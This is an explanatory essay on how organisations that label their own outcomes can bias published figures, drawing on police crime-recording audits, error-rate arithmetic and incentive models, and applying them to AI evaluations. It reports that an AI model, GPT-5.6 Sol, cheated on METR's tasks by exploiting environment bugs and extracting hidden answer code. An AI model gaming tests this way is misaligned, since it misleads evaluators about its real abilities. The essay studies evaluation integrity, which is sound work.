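# Self-assigned outcome labels and the integrity of AI evaluations

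## What it means for an organisation to label its own outcomes

Police forces, banks, hospitals and AI developers publish figures about their own performance, and most of those figures are built from many small decisions about how to classify events. An outcome label is the category given to one event or test run, such as "felony", "bad loan", "solved", "harmful" or "incident". The measured party is the organisation whose performance or safety the figure is meant to show. When it also decides the categories, its labels are self-assigned. This is common and often hard to avoid, because the measured party usually holds the records.

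Suppose one man punches another in New York, and the officer who takes the complaint sees a swollen face and records a misdemeanor assault. Under the penal law, injuring someone on purpose is a class A misdemeanor (New York State Senate, *Assault in the third degree*), while causing serious injury on purpose, or a lesser one with a weapon, is a class D felony (New York State Senate, *Assault in the second degree*, 2024). When a hospital finds that the victim's jaw is broken, the police upgrade the misdemeanor to a felony. Vital City, a New York policy journal, gives this as an ordinary example of reclassification. Only felony assaults belong to the seven "major crimes" that the police commissioner announces each month, so the headline count omits this assault until the upgrade. Even with an X-ray, somebody has to judge what the attacker intended, because without a weapon the felony usually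 requires an intent to injure seriously.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced a similar choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, because in some runs the model exploited the test environment instead of solving the task. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if these runs count as failures (METR's standard method), 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

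### From event to figure

In both cases the figure comes at the end of the same six steps.

| Step | A reported assault | A test run of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One man punches another | The model attempts a task |
| Record | An officer writes a complaint report | Software saves the transcript and the answer |
| Label | The officer picks an offence and a severity | A script, a person or an AI judge marks the run solved, failed or void |
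| Count | The department adds up the month's major crimes | The tester adds up the solved tasks |
| Rate | Change on the same month a year earlier | Solved tasks as a share of valid runs |
| Public claim | The commissioner announces a fall in crime | The developer announces a score |

An AI judge is a language model that labels the outputs or actions of an AI system. A labelling rule is the written definition used to assign a label, such as a statute or a scoring guide.

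Several people may handle a label before and after it is counted. In New York, according to Vital City, a supervisor approves the officer's choice, and a precinct unit may change it within a day or two. Detectives can ask for a reclassification later, and a Data Integrity Unit outside the precinct's chain of command samples complaints over the following weeks and months. District attorneys have no say. The Data Integrity Unit is still part of the police department, so the department is checking its own labels. Washington had a comparable unit until about 2013. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) describes how the department disbanded the unit without replacing it, which left the checking mostly to supervisors within the police districts.

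The same report shows how much a label depends on the rule used to assign it. An assault with pepper spray may be a "simple assault" under the D.C. Code but has to be classified as aggravated under the FBI's definitions. The two systems also count differently, and for 2025 they gave 126 and 116 homicides. The inspectors regard both numbers as correct. A label can only be wrong relative to a rule, so anyone alleging mislabelling first has to specify the rule.

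### Four ways to change the figure without changing the events

The first is to leave an event out of the records. In August 2025 a Washington police supervisor who believed that three calls concerned a single event told a dispatcher to log them under one complaint number. They turned out to be three burglaries. The dispatcher queried the instruction and the department recorded all three. If it had not, two burglaries would have been missing from the records even though no one had mislabelled anything. A developer that keeps no log of a model's actions loses events in the same way, and reviewing its labels later will not recover them.

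Downgrading comes one step later, when someone records the event but gives it a less serious label than the labelling rule requires. The broken-jaw case is downgraded if it stays a misdemeanor after the hospital report arrives. New York has a history of downgrading crimes, and DNAinfo (2013) reported on a police audit that found thousands of examples.

A correctly labelled case can still be left out of the count. In a re-audit, where an independent party relabels a sample of the same records and compares the results, the Chicago Office of Inspector General (2023) checked the police codes on assault-related reports against the written narratives and found 3.1% misclassified. That is within the error rate of up to 10% that the FBI's training and advisory unit accepts, as the follow-up by the Chicago Office of Inspector General (2023) noted. But the inspectors also found a 24% undercount of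 victim offences, because the department had not followed the reporting rule for crimes against persons. They did not check whether the narratives were true, so the 3.1% covers only errors in coding them. In AI testing, cases are usually excluded by voiding runs. When METR discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

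The last way is to correct the figure after announcing it. In March 2025 the New York police announced 7,821 major crimes for February, 135 of them on the subway. A year later their comparison figures for that month were 8,250 and 162, which turned a celebrated 15.1% fall in subway crime into a slight rise. Late reporting cannot explain this, since the department files each crime under the date someone first reported it. Vital City checked 95 monthly totals from 2018 to November 2025 and found that every one had later gone up, by 2.7% on average. Its main proposal is to publish a revision table beside each month's new numbers, showing how figures changed after their first release.

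Corrections can also distort a figure that was roughly right if the review is one-sided, meaning that it rechecks only the unfavourable labels or only the favourable ones. For example, a developer that rereads only its model's failed runs for faulty tests will find some and raise the score, but leave undeserved passes uncorrected.

### The labels that AI developers assign

Developers decide, at one time or another:

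- whether a model solved a task or failed it, which feeds the benchmark scores in launch announcements;
- whether an output is harmful or safe, which feeds the rates in safety reports;
- whether a test run is valid or void, which sets the denominator for both;
- whether a model has reached a risk threshold, meaning a capability level at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards;
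- whether an event during a system's use is an incident, which can decide whether outsiders hear of it at all.

An unfavourable label makes the measured party look worse, and in AI it isn't always obvious which label that is. "Failed" is unfavourable in a test of programming skill, but "solved" is unfavourable in a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon. Similarly, a developer would find METR's 11.3 hours disappointing when advertising a model but reassuring when assessing its risks.

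Threshold labels are also much rarer than the others. A developer may label thousands of outputs, and an outsider can relabel a sample of them and report an error rate. The developer decides about a given threshold perhaps once per model, so an outsider can dispute that decision but can't estimate an error rate by sampling.

### Three problems that look similar

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways in which a model's reported performance can mislead. Many of them, such as training on test items, leave every outcome label correct. The paper cites Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, whose score on a set of programming problems called HumanEval rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. The extra programs did pass, so "solved" was the right label for them, but a pass was now weaker evidence of the model's ability on new problems.

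An organisation can also get a better result by choosing favourable test conditions, though the clearest recent example involves no bad faith. ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, is a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test), where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the adapter. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the first compares models through one common interface, while the second measures how well a model does with the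 tools its own developer built for it.

The problem arose at the last step, the public claim. No one relabelled a game to get from 62.7% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, a caveat TNW admits it left out when it printed the comparison. OpenAI's launch post quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but the quote doesn't mention that ARC Prize measured this on the adapter.

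When a model breaks a test's rules, its conduct is part of the event, which is separate from how a person later labels the run. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did both, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A tester who misses the exploit and writes "solved" is mistaken about what happened, but may be honest.

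### Error, bias and falsification

A wrong label can be an honest error, as when the officer did not know about the jaw or misread the rule. It can come from biased judgement, where the labeller sincerely believes each decision but leans towards the convenient answer in unclear cases. Or it can be deliberate falsification, where the labeller knows which label the rule requires and writes another. Blame and remedy depend heavily on which it was, but the count is the same in all three cases.

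Facts that arrive late can push a figure consistently in one direction without any bias, so direction alone doesn't show that the original errors were dishonest. In New York's crime records, murder has the largest upward revisions, 13.5% on average, almost entirely because some victims die weeks after the attack or because the medical examiner needs time to establish a cause of death. Car theft is the only major crime whose count tends to fall, since some cars reported stolen turn out to have been towed.

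Subway crime figures are harder to interpret. The police revised them upward by about 2.2% a year between 2018 and 2022, and by 11.2% for the 2025 months. Vital City offers three explanations: auditors may be looking harder at subway complaints, newly assigned officers may know the categories less well, or commanders may be pressing for less serious labels, which auditors then catch. It concludes that the data are not enough to tell which is right. In March 2025 the department removed a transit captain after an Internal Affairs audit found that he had allegedly told subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify legitimate complaints. The department confirmed that a "handful" of reports were intentionally misclassified, but said that these barely affected his district's totals. If that is right, they explain very little of the citywide rise. The evidence of intent came from investigators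 who examined particular reports, and could not have come from the monthly totals.

The evidence from Washington has the opposite gap. Staff there told the inspector general's team that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit anticipated or desired crime trends. A supervisor who expects crime to fall and interprets doubtful reports accordingly may be sincere, but one who overrules clear reports because they want a fall is not. The inspectors did not set out to test individual cases, so their report is evidence of pressure on the labels but gives no estimate of how many were wrong.

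Leech and colleagues address intent in AI research by looking at the practice instead of the score, marking each practice on their list according to whether it could plausibly happen by accident. Training on test items that slipped in with a web crawl could be accidental, while looking at the results and then picking the most favourable harness could not.

### Three hard cases

A developer can run a public benchmark itself without labelling its own outcomes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own harness, where the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI chose the conditions and published the result, but the game's fixed mechanics determine whether a player has finished a level, so this is not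 self-labelling by the definition at the start of this section. It would become self-labelling if staff graded free-text answers or decided afterwards which crashed runs to void.

Labels from a developer's own AI judge are self-assigned, even though no employee reads the outputs. The developer picks the judge model, writes its instructions and sets the cut-off. If the instructions tell the judge to mark an answer harmful only when it contains a complete recipe, every recipe with one step missing will be labelled safe. Automation has some value because it removes the temptation to shade individual cases. But the developer still controls the labels by controlling the procedure, so the definition of self-assigned labels has to cover procedures the developer controls as well as labels its staff assign directly.

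The most awkward of the three cases is the outside tester who applies the developer's own rule. METR, a third-party evaluator, concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR made that judgement itself, so the label was not self-assigned, but OpenAI had written the definition of "Critical". OpenAI also supplied some of the benchmark scores METR relied on after METR's own measurement proved unreliable, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential material. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. An outside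 evaluator can therefore make its own judgement and still depend on the developer for the rule, the evidence and permission to publish.

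## How self-assigned labels bias a rate: the arithmetic and the incentives

The rate of bad outcomes that an organisation publishes depends on three numbers. Let p be the true share of bad outcomes, s the share of bad outcomes that the labeller marks as bad, and f the share of good outcomes that the labeller also marks as bad. The published rate, q, is then:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term covers the bad outcomes that got the right label, and the second adds the good outcomes mislabeled as bad. Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges.

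Suppose a developer tests a model 1,000 times and 100 of the runs are truly bad, so p is 10%. Its labellers catch 95 of them (s = 95%) and wrongly mark 9 of the 900 good runs as bad (f = 1%). The published rate is 10.4%. By the next quarter the model is no better, but the labellers have begun to label borderline failures as good, and s has dropped to 75%. Now 75 bad runs and 9 good ones are labelled bad, and the published rate is 8.4%. An outsider who assumed the labelling was as strict as before would conclude that the true rate had fallen from 10% to 7.9%.

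Consistently lax labelling distorts a trend much less. If s had been 75% all along, a real halving of bad outcomes from 10% to 5% would have moved the published rate from 8.4% to 4.7%. In general, the published rate changes by s − f times the real change in p, so consistent labelling understates the change but gets its direction right. A comparison becomes unreliable when the labelling differs between the two figures, whether they cover different quarters or different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse one set of error rates for an AI judge across several models only if they assume that the judge treats all of them alike.

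### Which way the error runs

An imperfect labeller can make the rate too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the crossover point. In the notation used here, the published rate is too high when p is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when p is above it. In their example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is under 75% and understates it if the true accuracy is higher. For the developer with 1,000 runs, the crossover was 16.7% when s was 95%, so the figure was slightly too high. When s dropped to 75%, the crossover fell to 3.8% and the figure became clearly too low.

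Near the crossover, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, checked its classifier against 200 packages. The classifier missed 11 of the 63 vulnerable packages and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 harmless ones. Its raw rate of 26.1% was almost the same as the corrected rate of 26.5%. The raw rate is therefore good enough for estimating how common vulnerabilities are, but the classifier can still be wrong about a particular package.

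When bad outcomes are rare, false alarms outnumber correct bad labels. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to search police crash reports for documented pregnancies and fetal harm, warns that when the true rate is near one in a thousand, almost any false-alarm rate produces more false cases than true ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are bad, and the labels flag 95% of the bad runs (s) and 1% of the others (f). That would yield 95 correct bad labels and 999 wrong ones, so the published rate would be about eleven times the true rate. A developer that reports on rare, dangerous behaviour therefore has a good reason to recheck the runs labelled bad.

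Both s and f are also averages. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that labelling errors may be concentrated in the riskiest and most widely seen items, in which case error rates measured on a convenient sample will not apply to the published figure.

A low s can make a figure useless. The AI judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) monitored agents that carry out transactions for customers, and it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. Scaling up a reported rate of zero still gives zero, so no arithmetic can recover the true rate from it.

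### Rechecking only the bad labels

A review that checks only the cases labelled bad can remove bad labels but can't add any, so the count can only fall. Whether this makes the rate more accurate depends on which kind of error was larger initially. The table shows the effect of such a review on two labellers' results, assuming a true rate of 10% and a reviewer who errs 5% of the time.

| Per 1,000 runs, of which 100 are truly bad | s = 95%, f = 5% | s = 70%, f = 1% |
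|---|---|---|
| Bad runs with a bad label | 95 | 70 |
| Good runs with a bad label | 45 | 9 |
| Published rate before the review | 14.0% | 7.9% |
| Bad runs that keep the bad label | 90.25 | 66.5 |
| Good runs that keep the bad label | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| Published rate after the review | about 9.3% | about 6.7% |

The first labeller raised many false alarms. The review clears nearly all of them, but also wrongly clears about five genuine failures, and brings the rate within a percentage point of the true value. The second labeller mainly erred by missing 30 failures, which the reviewer never checks because they were labelled good. In this case the review moves the rate further from the true value, even though about seven in ten of the reviewer's corrections are right. The developer could still document every correction honestly.

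Relabelling every run may not fix the bias either. If the same reviewer relabelled all 1,000 runs from scratch, the rate would be 14.0% for both labellers, since a 5% error rate on 900 good runs produces 45 false alarms. The second labeller's figure would go from 2.1 points too low to 4 points too high. A full review helps if the reviewer is more accurate than the original labeller, or if someone measures both error rates on an audit sample and corrects the published rate.

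### When relabelling pays

Incentives bear on biased and dishonest labelling, though not on honest error. In the simplest model, someone who knowingly downgrades an event weighs the gain against the expected cost, and downgrading pays when:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

If a manager gains $10,000 by taking one failure out of the count, a 2% chance of losing $300,000 won't deter them, because the expected loss is only $6,000. Raising the chance to 5% makes the expected loss $15,000, which is enough to deter them. This model leaves out conscience, which stops many people from doing things they would profit from.

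Auditors are least likely to detect a biased label where the labelling rule is vague, because it is hard to prove that a defensible label was wrong. The pressure will therefore probably affect doubtful cases first, where nobody has to lie. A manager who orders a review of only the cases labelled as failures will get a lower failure rate even if every reviewer is sincere.

The gain from changing a single label also varies, especially when a reward depends on a cut-off. Suppose a team earns a $50,000 bonus if fewer than 100 of its 1,000 runs carry a bad label, and each run it downgrades adds $5,000 in expected penalties. A team with 92 bad labels has nothing to gain from downgrading. A team with 130 would have to downgrade 31 runs, at an expected cost of $155,000, which is more than the bonus. But a team with 103 can collect the bonus by downgrading only four, at an expected cost of $20,000.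 Any team with 100 to 108 bad labels would gain by downgrading enough runs to reach 99. Across many teams, we would therefore expect a cluster of results just on the good side of the cut-off and a gap just on the other side, a pattern that researchers have found at exam pass marks.

Such a cluster is weak evidence about any one team, because teams near the line also have the most reason to fix real faults, and some will land on 99 by chance. The test can't be used for decisions about AI risk thresholds, which are too rare to form a cluster.

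### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Two often-quoted "laws" describe what happens to figures under this kind of pressure, and the better-known one comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. According to his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank used this finding to argue for lifting its controls on lending, but the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference, Goodhart proposed that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control.

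Goodhart's main explanation for the British case was that the banks, newly free to compete, offered much more attractive deposits. That changes what total deposits mean even if the banks count every deposit correctly. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is Strathern's later rewording.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog post reproducing an unsourced first-person account, apparently by Goodhart, makes a point closer to labelling. Authorities that set a target often want to show that they met it, and they may not intervene when they see the regulated party manipulating the result. The chance of detection then depends partly on someone who also benefits from the manipulation.

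In *Reforms as experiments*, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) argued that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, and that ambiguity protects them if a programme fails. He later proposed what is now called Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Officers can raise it by not recording a complaint until they have solved it. They can also arrange a lighter sentence for a burglar who confesses to other burglaries, possibly including some he did not commit, which corrupts criminal justice as well as the clearance rate.

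Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, had held up fairly well, and he wanted researchers to find out why. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in Issues in Science and Technology, treats the decay of every metric under enough pressure as inevitable, which is a stronger claim than Goodhart's or Campbell's observations support.

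### Models of effort, checking and faking

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task encourages effort on it but draws effort away from the others. If it draws away enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even when the measure is accurate and the worker responds strongly to bonuses. This holds only if the worker will do a reasonable amount of every task without a bonus. Careful labelling is usually one of the unmeasured tasks. A testing team that earns a bonus for a low failure rate has a reason to fix faults, but the bonus doesn't reward it for recording the ones it couldn't fix.

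*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proves that a fixed, published AI benchmark can't reward a developer for improving on anything outside it. An evaluator who draws tasks at random from a hidden set does better, provided the developer believes that tasks it neglects might come up. With each round, though, the developer learns more about what the evaluator tests. The paper assumes that the evaluator scores the answers. Hidden tasks would be much less useful if the developer marked its own.

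Checking labels costs money, so it matters which ones an outsider checks. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which only one party knows the true outcome unless someone pays to verify it. Under its assumptions, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. Nobody checks the accounts of a borrower who pays the fixed sum owed, but a borrower who claims to be unable to pay has to submit to verification. The checks therefore fall on claims that benefit the person making them. By the same logic, an outsider should concentrate on a measured party's favourable labels, which a review of failures alone never examines. Finding the errors can still take many checks. For the second labeller in the table, the 30 missed failures are scattered among 921 good labels, so 50 random checks would find fewer than two of them on average.

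Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg looked at the opposite situation in 1989. In their model, nobody can verify the outcome, but faking it takes resources, such as the effort of doctoring records. Honest reporting is the better choice if the reward for each small improvement in the reported result is worth less than the resources needed to fake it. A reward that rises gradually can meet this condition, but a bonus that depends on a cut-off usually doesn't, because changing a single label can earn the whole bonus.

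Regulators may also have a little trustworthy data of their own. In an example from *Elicitability* (2025), a drug company tells an agency how often its drug works, and the agency can afford to try the drug on only one randomly chosen patient. If the company's payment depends on both its report and that patient's result, the company has a reason to report its honest estimate, even though one patient is far too few to replicate its study.

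One standard way to do this is to charge the company the square of the difference between its reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Its expected charge is lowest when it reports what it believes. But the incentive to avoid small lies is weak. If the company believes its failure rate is 10% but reports 5%, its expected charge rises by only 0.25% of the maximum. If the lower figure were worth $10,000 in publicity, the maximum charge would have to exceed $4 million to deter the lie.

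### Which measures come to light

An evaluator may not know that a useful measure exists. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ask when the party being evaluated would disclose one. In their model, a payer offers a price for a task without knowing what it will cost the agent. The agent knows of a metric related to the cost and decides, before learning the task's cost, whether to tell the payer about the metric. They find that the agent gains by revealing metrics that identify the hardest tasks and concealing metrics that identify the easiest. For example, a university would tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrols, but not how much it expects from private donors.

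Suppose a task is worth $150 to the payer, and the agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The payer's best single offer is $75, which leaves the agent with an average surplus of about $28.10. If a metric identifies the tasks that cost the agent more than $90, the payer offers $100 for those and still $75 for the rest, so the agent's average surplus rises to about $28.60. If the metric instead identifies the tasks that cost less than $20, the payer offers only $20 for those and $85 for the rest, and the average surplus falls to about $23.10.

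Sometimes the agent does best by revealing a deliberately noisy version of the metric, which can also benefit the payer if the agent would otherwise have revealed nothing. Wang and colleagues assume throughout that the agent can't lie about the values of a metric it has revealed. Self-assigned labels break that assumption, and a developer that can skew the values in its favor has less to fear from revealing that a metric exists.

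### Why the measured party may still be the best labeller

The people who perform a task often know most about it, as Wang and colleagues point out. An outside labeller with no stake in the result but a poor grasp of the facts might catch 80% of bad runs and wrongly flag 8% of good ones. If 10% of runs are bad, this labeller would report a rate of 15.2%. The developer's lenient staff, who caught 75% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, reported 8.4%, which is closer to the true rate.

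The incentives can also favour severe labels. If a developer labels a dangerous output safe and somebody is hurt, it may face a lawsuit or lose customers, and the mistake will be in its own records. When that prospect outweighs the embarrassment of a higher rate, the developer has reason to label severely. A nervous safety team with s at 99% and f at 10% would report 18.9%, almost twice the true rate. An agency that needs to show a large problem to win its budget has a similar incentive.

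A shared commercial interest may also have no detectable effect on the labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested an AI judge from the same vendor as one of the four models it assessed. The judge's net error was 4.1 percentage points on that model's items and 3.9 points on the other three models' items, so there was no sign of favouritism. But the judge never saw which model had produced an item, and a company that labels its own product usually can't be blinded in this way. The human labellers whose answers were used for comparison also saw the judge's verdict on their forms, which may have biased their answers towards it.

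### What theory leaves open

None of these models gives the size of the effect. With f at 1%, a published rate of 8.4% fits a true rate of 10% with an s of 75% and a true rate of 7.9% with an s of 95% equally well. Outsiders rarely know the gain, the chance of detection or the penalty in a real organisation, and they can't calculate how many of its staff would refuse a downgrade that would benefit them. Estimating s and f requires a re-audit.

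## Police and bank records checked a second time

A re-audit estimates how many bad outcomes the original labeller missed and how many good ones it wrongly marked as bad, by counting the disagreements in each direction. The sample has to include records with favourable labels, because any missed crimes or bad loans will be among them. The second labeller has to use the original labeller's rule, or it will count a change of definition as an error. The second labeller can also be wrong, so a careful re-audit gives the first one a chance to object.

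### The 2014 inspection in England and Wales

*Crime-recording* (2014) is one of the largest re-audits of police records. HMIC, then the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reviewed 10,267 reports of crime from all 43 forces.

Most reports reach the police by telephone. A call-handler opens an incident log under a code such as "burglary", and somebody later closes it, perhaps under a different code, and decides whether to create a crime record. HMIC drew its sample by opening code, because a sample drawn by closing code would miss a burglary that an officer had closed as a "suspicious incident". Its auditors listened to the original calls and applied the Home Office's counting rules, which require the police to record a crime against an identified victim if the reported facts probably amount to one and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. Forces could dispute a finding, but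 HMIC made the final decision. The records came from the 12 months to October 2013, before HMIC announced the inspection, so forces could not have improved their recording because of it.

The auditors found 6,880 crimes in the main sample that forces should have recorded. After weighting the results by type of crime, size of force and reporting route, HMIC estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of such crimes (give or take 2 points), or more than 800,000 a year. Forces missed 11% of burglaries and 14% of criminal damage, but 26% of sexual offences and 33% of violent crimes.

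96% of the crime records had the correct classification. Downgrading was therefore a minor problem compared with crimes that were never counted, as it also was in the Chicago re-audit.

Forces also recorded 98% of crimes when staff in a central recording unit took the report directly, against 81% of those that began as incident logs. Part of this gap may be due to the type of case, since call-handlers mainly sent the less serious ones to the central units. HMIC found another 912 crimes on separate computer systems kept by some specialist departments, including those that dealt with vulnerable children and adults. Forces had recorded only 500 of them. HMIC left these crimes out of its national estimate, so 81% may be too high.

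The audit looked for crimes that forces had failed to record, but not for incidents they had wrongly recorded as crimes. HMIC defended this by citing its earlier checks, which had found no over-recorded crime in almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces and only one in over 300 incidents from Kent.

### Crimes that forces cancelled

Forces could also cancel the record of a crime, usually because additional information that the police could verify showed that no crime had taken place. If a man reports his car stolen and then remembers parking it elsewhere, cancelling the record is correct. Doubt about whether a crime happened is not enough. In one case, officers fully investigated a 13-year-old's report of rape, found no witnesses or other proof, and cancelled the record. HMIC judged this wrong because nothing had established that the rape did not happen.

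HMIC reviewed 3,246 cancellations and judged 664 of them incorrect: 220 of 1,077 for rape, 256 of 1,362 for violence and 188 of 807 for robbery. The overall error rate is 20.5%. If the cancellations were a simple random sample, the standard error would be:

√(0.205 × 0.795 / 3,246) ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.4 points either way, so the range would run from 19.1% to 21.8%.

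That range is too precise. HMIC describes the cancellation figures as indicative, not representative. Lancashire contributed 142 cancellations and London's Metropolitan Police only 90, although the Metropolitan Police had over seven times as many crimes in the incident sample. HMIC found mistakes in 49 of Hampshire's 88 cancellations and in none of Staffordshire's 88, so a national rate depends heavily on how much weight each force gets. The 1.4 points don't include that uncertainty.

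Wrong cancellations had little effect on the crime total. Forces cancelled 3.1% of the crimes they recorded, so if a fifth of cancellations were wrong, the wrong ones removed about 0.6% of recorded crime. They mattered far more to the victims, some of whose investigations ended too early.

### Why HMIC did not conclude that the police had fiddled the figures

HMIC classified the causes of 1,159 cases in which police should have recorded a crime from an incident log but did not. It attributed about half to inadequate supervision and 21% to ignorance of particular rules. In most of the rest, the police or the victim had stopped pursuing the matter, for example after missed appointments or unreturned calls.

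The inspectors looked for dishonesty. In April 2014 a parliamentary committee had called it incontrovertible that targets gave the police an incentive to misrecord crime. HMIC wrote to 20 of the committee's witnesses who appeared to have direct evidence of this. Two responded, but neither they nor a former Metropolitan Police officer whom the inspectors interviewed could substantiate the allegation. HMIC said that it was not running a criminal investigation and could not establish the motive behind every wrong decision.

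This did not clear the police of misconduct. HMIC had written in its interim report that the failure rate was too high to assume that no one had behaved unethically. Several forces accepted that pressure to perform had distorted their recording in the past. On its visits, HMIC also found an email in which an assistant chief constable complained that figures for burglary, robbery and similar crimes were too high, and told staff to investigate such reports before recording them. That instruction broke the counting rules and was likely to lower the count, but an officer who followed it may have believed it was proper procedure.

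The errors mostly left crimes out, but this does not show that officers did so deliberately. Although the counting rules set a low standard of proof, many officers thought they needed more evidence before they could record a crime. Someone who sincerely applies too high a standard will miss many crimes and invent almost none. A re-audit can measure how often officers failed to record crimes, but evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as emails, interviews or an investigation of particular officers.

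### What later inspections found

Police-recorded crime lost its status as a National Statistic in January 2014, when the UK Statistics Authority decided that the underlying data might not be reliable. The Scottish Police Authority's *SPA Freedom of Information response on accredited crime statistics* (2024) explains that the figures are still official statistics but no longer accredited ones. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes them, still notes in a release covering the year to March 2026 that they were found not to meet the standard for accreditation.

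Police recording of crime has improved a great deal. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* gives the results of each round of inspections, which the renamed inspectorate has repeated since 2014.

| Share of reported crimes that forces recorded | 2014 | 2016–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crime, excluding fraud | 80.5% | 89.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
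| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The last column is not directly comparable with the others because the Home Office changed the recording rule in May 2023. When a victim reports stalking, harassment or coercive behaviour together with another offence by the same person, the police now normally record only one crime. This reduces the number of crimes that forces could fail to record. HMICFRS still attributes much of the latest rise to better recording, but the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* says that the results cannot be compared with earlier rounds. Up to 2021–22, recording of all crime improved by 12.4 points.

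Better recording can raise the published crime total even when crime hasn't increased. If victims report the same number of crimes and forces record 92.9% of them instead of 80.5%, the total rises by 15%. For violent crime, an increase from 66.9% to 90.0% would raise the total by 35%. The Office for Statistics Regulation confirms that better recording contributed to the rise in recorded crime between 2015 and 2020.

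The newer inspections also look for crimes that forces should not have recorded. HMICFRS found 379 of these among 16,257 recorded crimes, or 2.3%. Some were duplicates, and others were entries that staff had made just in case. Forces recorded about 5.31 million crimes in the year to March 2025. Removing 2.3% and then allowing for the 5.2% of crimes that forces missed gives a corrected total of about 5.47 million. The published total was missing about 285,000 crimes, but it was only about 3% too low because the wrongly recorded crimes partly offset the missing ones.

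Some kinds of report remain much less reliable. Inspectors reread incidents that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person, and found that only 51.9% of the crimes in them had been recorded. Half of the missing crimes were harassment. The Office for Statistics Regulation also notes that the share of crimes Sussex recorded fell from 94.6% when inspectors visited in 2016 to 85.6% in the 2021–22 round.

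The regulator thinks the return of outside audits in 2014 was a major reason for the improvement, and the nine forces it interviewed agreed. There were no comparable uninspected forces, so this conclusion rests partly on the forces' own accounts, but the timing also supports it. HMIC compared police records with a national household survey that asks people which crimes they suffered and reported. In 2004, soon after a new recording standard and a programme of outside audits began, the police recorded over 90% of the comparable crimes that victims said they had reported. The audits ended in 2007, and by 2012/13 the share had fallen to about 70%. By 2013/14 it had risen to 81%, which matches HMIC's own estimate. Performance targets may also have contributed to the decline, as HMIC believed.

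### Revisions to New York's crime figures

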